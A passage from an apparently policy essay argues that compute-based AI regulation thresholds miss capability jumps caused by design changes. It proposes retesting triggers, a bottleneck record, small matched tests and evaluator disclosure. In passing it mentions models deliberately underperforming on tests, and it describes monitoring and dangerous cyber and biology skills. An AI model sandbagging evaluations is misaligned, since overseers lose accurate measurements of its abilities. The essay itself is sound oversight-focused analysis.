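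Earlier versions of the companies' frameworks came closer to covering changes in model design. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever "effective compute" doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the computation. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at sixfold. But effective compute rises only when a change improves a model's general performance. The negative multipliers that let DeltaNet learn parity left its general performance about the same, so they would hardly have raised its effective compute.

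Later frameworks rely more on schedules, releases and measured abilities as triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports, which the February 2026 version required every three to six months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework called for regular tests, and extra tests for any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered every frontier model the company planned to release, and smaller updates that proved unexpectedly capable. None of these triggers mentions a new tokenizer or type of input.

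Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for the research, internal use and public release stages. These stages matter for early warning because a new design can produce a skill long before anyone outside the company can use the model.

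### Gaining a skill without crossing the threshold

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 50 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both the European and Californian thresholds. If its developer trained it again with only one change, the negative multipliers that raised DeltaNet's parity score from chance to perfect, the amount of computation would be the same. The new skill would therefore not move the model over any threshold based on computation.

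Parity is harmless, but the same gap exists in more sensitive fields. By this rule, the genome model Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training nucleotides, took only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It might also fall outside both laws because a model that works only with DNA may not count as general-purpose.

Because of algorithmic progress, compute thresholds can miss broadly capable models too. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

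In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) writes that the totals include reinforcement learning. California's definition also includes it, so these Claude models are not "frontier models" under the state's law. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out higher totals for the largest models, such as Claude Fable.

### Why keep a compute threshold?

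Training computation is still useful as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records of computer use. A model can't lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on a test. A threshold also spares most small companies, which was one of the California Legislature's stated aims.

Computation probably also predicts broad abilities better than narrow ones. Kaplan nevertheless called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods were about three times as efficient. If so, training an equally capable model today would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

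Since June, Anthropic has proposed a lower training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

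David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. He said that leading models used about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's figures, disclosed four days later, suggest that the gap is much smaller for many leading models. The threshold could still burden smaller companies, though a revenue test like California's is one way to limit that burden.

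Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a threshold ten times lower would cover that ability for about two more years.

Limits based on pretraining loss would partly account for better designs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Such a limit would have picked up a recent change at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's loss on a fixed sample of its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

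Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sudden gain in one narrow skill would also barely change pretraining loss. A loss limit could therefore supplement a compute threshold, but neither can replace tests of particular skills.

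### Retesting after a change of design

The simplest remedy would be for the Code's examples of trigger points to include changes in architecture, tokenizer, and types of input and output. This is an inference from the experiments on spelling, recall and state tracking, not a regulator's published proposal.

Developers change their models constantly, so the rule would need a workable definition of a material change. It could count any change that alters what information reaches a later part of the model, or what the model can do with it. That would cover a new tokenizer, a new text encoder or a different kind of memory. It would also cover DeltaNet's negative multipliers, a tiny edit that a rule about "new architectures" might miss. Widening a layer or speeding up the software would not count.

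Large developers that have signed the Code already have to assess a new model before releasing it in Europe, so early warning would mainly help them know what to test. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4o's image generator covered the ability to write text but not the risk of forged receipts. A trigger would have changed little unless it had also led someone to ask what legible text in a realistic picture could be used for.

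The rule would create a new duty below the compute thresholds, and requiring a full risk assessment from every small developer would be disproportionate. Government institutes could do some of the work instead by testing components that developers publish openly. ByT5 was public well before anyone used it in an image generator, so an institute could have measured its spelling without Google's help.

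### A record of known bottlenecks

To decide which tests to run after a design change, evaluators need to know which skills the old design was holding back. Developers or institutes could keep a record of these bottlenecks. The Code already asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, to explain their assumptions, and to describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months. The record would give both the estimate and the plan a firmer basis, though the Code doesn't mention one. The table shows possible entries.

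| Component | What it hides or loses | Harmful skill it may hold back | Other ways to gain the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-blind text encoder | Spelling | Forging documents | Synthetic pictures of text, larger models |
| Image autoencoder | Thin strokes and small print | Forging detailed documents | Drawing pixels directly |
| Six-letter DNA tokens | Which single letter has changed | Predicting how mutations alter a pathogen | More data, larger models |
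| Fixed-size memory | Details of long texts | Tracing a flaw through a large program | A few attention layers, search tools |

Experiments support the two entries on lettering, but no matched comparison shows that DNA tokens or fixed-size memories limit the harmful skills listed beside them. Each entry should therefore include the strength of its evidence.

The last column is there because forecasters of spelling and lettering so often overlooked other routes.

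A published record could show malicious developers which weaknesses to fix, and this matters more for some entries than for others. DALL-E 2's developers openly described their system's problem with spelling, and the remedies had many honest uses. Few people need an entry about pathogens, and it could do far more harm. Institutes could publish entries like the one on spelling and share those like the one on pathogens only with vetted evaluators. Secrecy helps less when a weakness is easy to find, since a developer who tests a model on mutations will notice that it does badly.

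A warning must also reach the people who can act on it. Liu and colleagues wrote about fake signs in December 2022, more than two years before GPT-4o could forge receipts. That was enough time for companies to stop treating a picture of a receipt as proof of purchase. But the warning was in the ethics statement of a technical paper, and nobody had the job of passing it to accountants. A useful record would list who could act on each entry, such as banks, expense auditors or laboratories that make DNA to order.

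### Small tests before a full run

Matched tests on small models take very little compute compared with a full training run. Five runs of each design, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens per run, would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations in total, or roughly 0.001% of a training run at California's threshold.

Companies may already do most of this. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If so, they could add tests of narrow skills to the comparisons they already run. Tests of dangerous skills can use harmless substitutes. For example, an image generator can copy an invented form instead of a passport, and a genome model can predict mutations in a harmless bacterium.

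OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a related check for a later stage, arguing that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Results from matched tests would fit in such a document, though the proposal covers training in general and doesn't single out design changes.

A small test that finds no gain is weak reassurance, because some designs help much more at large scale. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In his invented figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, about the size of one run in the example above, and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who saw only the small result might dismiss the change. A positive result is more informative, so small tests are better for raising alarms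 than for declaring a design safe.

### What would false alarms cost?

Suppose a laboratory makes 500 design changes a year, and five of them would unlock a harmful skill. A quick screening test catches 80% of the dangerous changes and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A matched test of the flagged changes then catches 75% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. Experts examine the changes that both tests flag. These rates and the costs below are invented.

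| Stage | Changes examined | Dangerous | Harmless | Cost per change | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening | 500 | 5 | 495 | $2,000 | $1 million |
| Matched test | 54 | 4 | 50 | $50,000 | $2.7 million |
| Expert assessment | 5 | 3 | 2 | $1 million | $5 million |

Only four of the 54 alarms (about 7%) from the quick screening are real, even though the test is fairly accurate. If experts examined all 54, the programme would cost $55 million. The matched test cuts the total to $8.7 million but misses one of the four real dangers, so two of the original five dangerous changes get through.

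The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common dangerous changes are. If only one change in 1,000 were dangerous, more than 99% of the alarms from the quick screening would be false, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The real rate is unknown, but a laboratory could estimate it by running the screening for a year without acting on the results, then checking which changes had altered any narrow skill, harmful or not.

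For comparison, Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models requires about 20% more computation. A frontier developer that accepts this increase could easily afford the programme in the table, but a start-up could not. This is another reason for institutes to test public components themselves.

### Telling outsiders about a secret design

Outside evaluators can't choose the right tests if they don't know what has changed. The Code helps most here because signatories must give the AI Office a detailed description of a model's architecture on request. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must usually say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

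According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's policy requires an independent reviewer to examine a Risk Report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic decides that the published version is "significantly redacted". The bar for "highly capable" is very high, so a less capable model with one new dangerous skill would probably not qualify.

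Letting evaluators work inside the company is another way to protect secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work in a secure environment on the company's premises. They would assess the models' alignment and OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. Planned design changes are not on that list, but the arrangement could cover them.

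Evaluators could work without the full design if they knew which component the developer had changed, what information the new component passes on that the old one lost, and how the two performed in matched tests. For example, an evaluator who learns that the next model reads DNA one letter at a time knows which tests to run, while the same fact would give a competitor little help in building the model. Even a short description can reveal a valuable idea, though, so developers will want evaluators to keep it confidential. This proposal is an inference from how the earlier forecasts worked, and no law or company has adopted it.

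### Harmful skills that need broad ability

Many of the most dangerous skills don't depend on any one component. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity, in September 2026. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This work takes programming, planning and persistence, and no change of tokenizer would supply all three.

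For such skills, developers need to test the whole model directly and often. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and evaluators compare their success. Direct tests can also give some notice. Before it had enough evidence to be sure, OpenAI said that Astra might reach the Critical level, though it had already built the model by then.

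The design of a broadly capable model can still determine when it gains the last ability it needs for a harmful task. ChatGPT Images 2.0 combined knowledge of biology with legible text, and OpenAI had to add biological precautions to an image generator. The record of bottlenecks should therefore prioritize models that already have most of the abilities a harmful task requires. For example, if a model easily finds software flaws in short programs, a fixed-size memory that loses the details of long programs may be all that keeps it from finding flaws in those too. Evaluators should test such a model again as soon as its developer adds attention layers.
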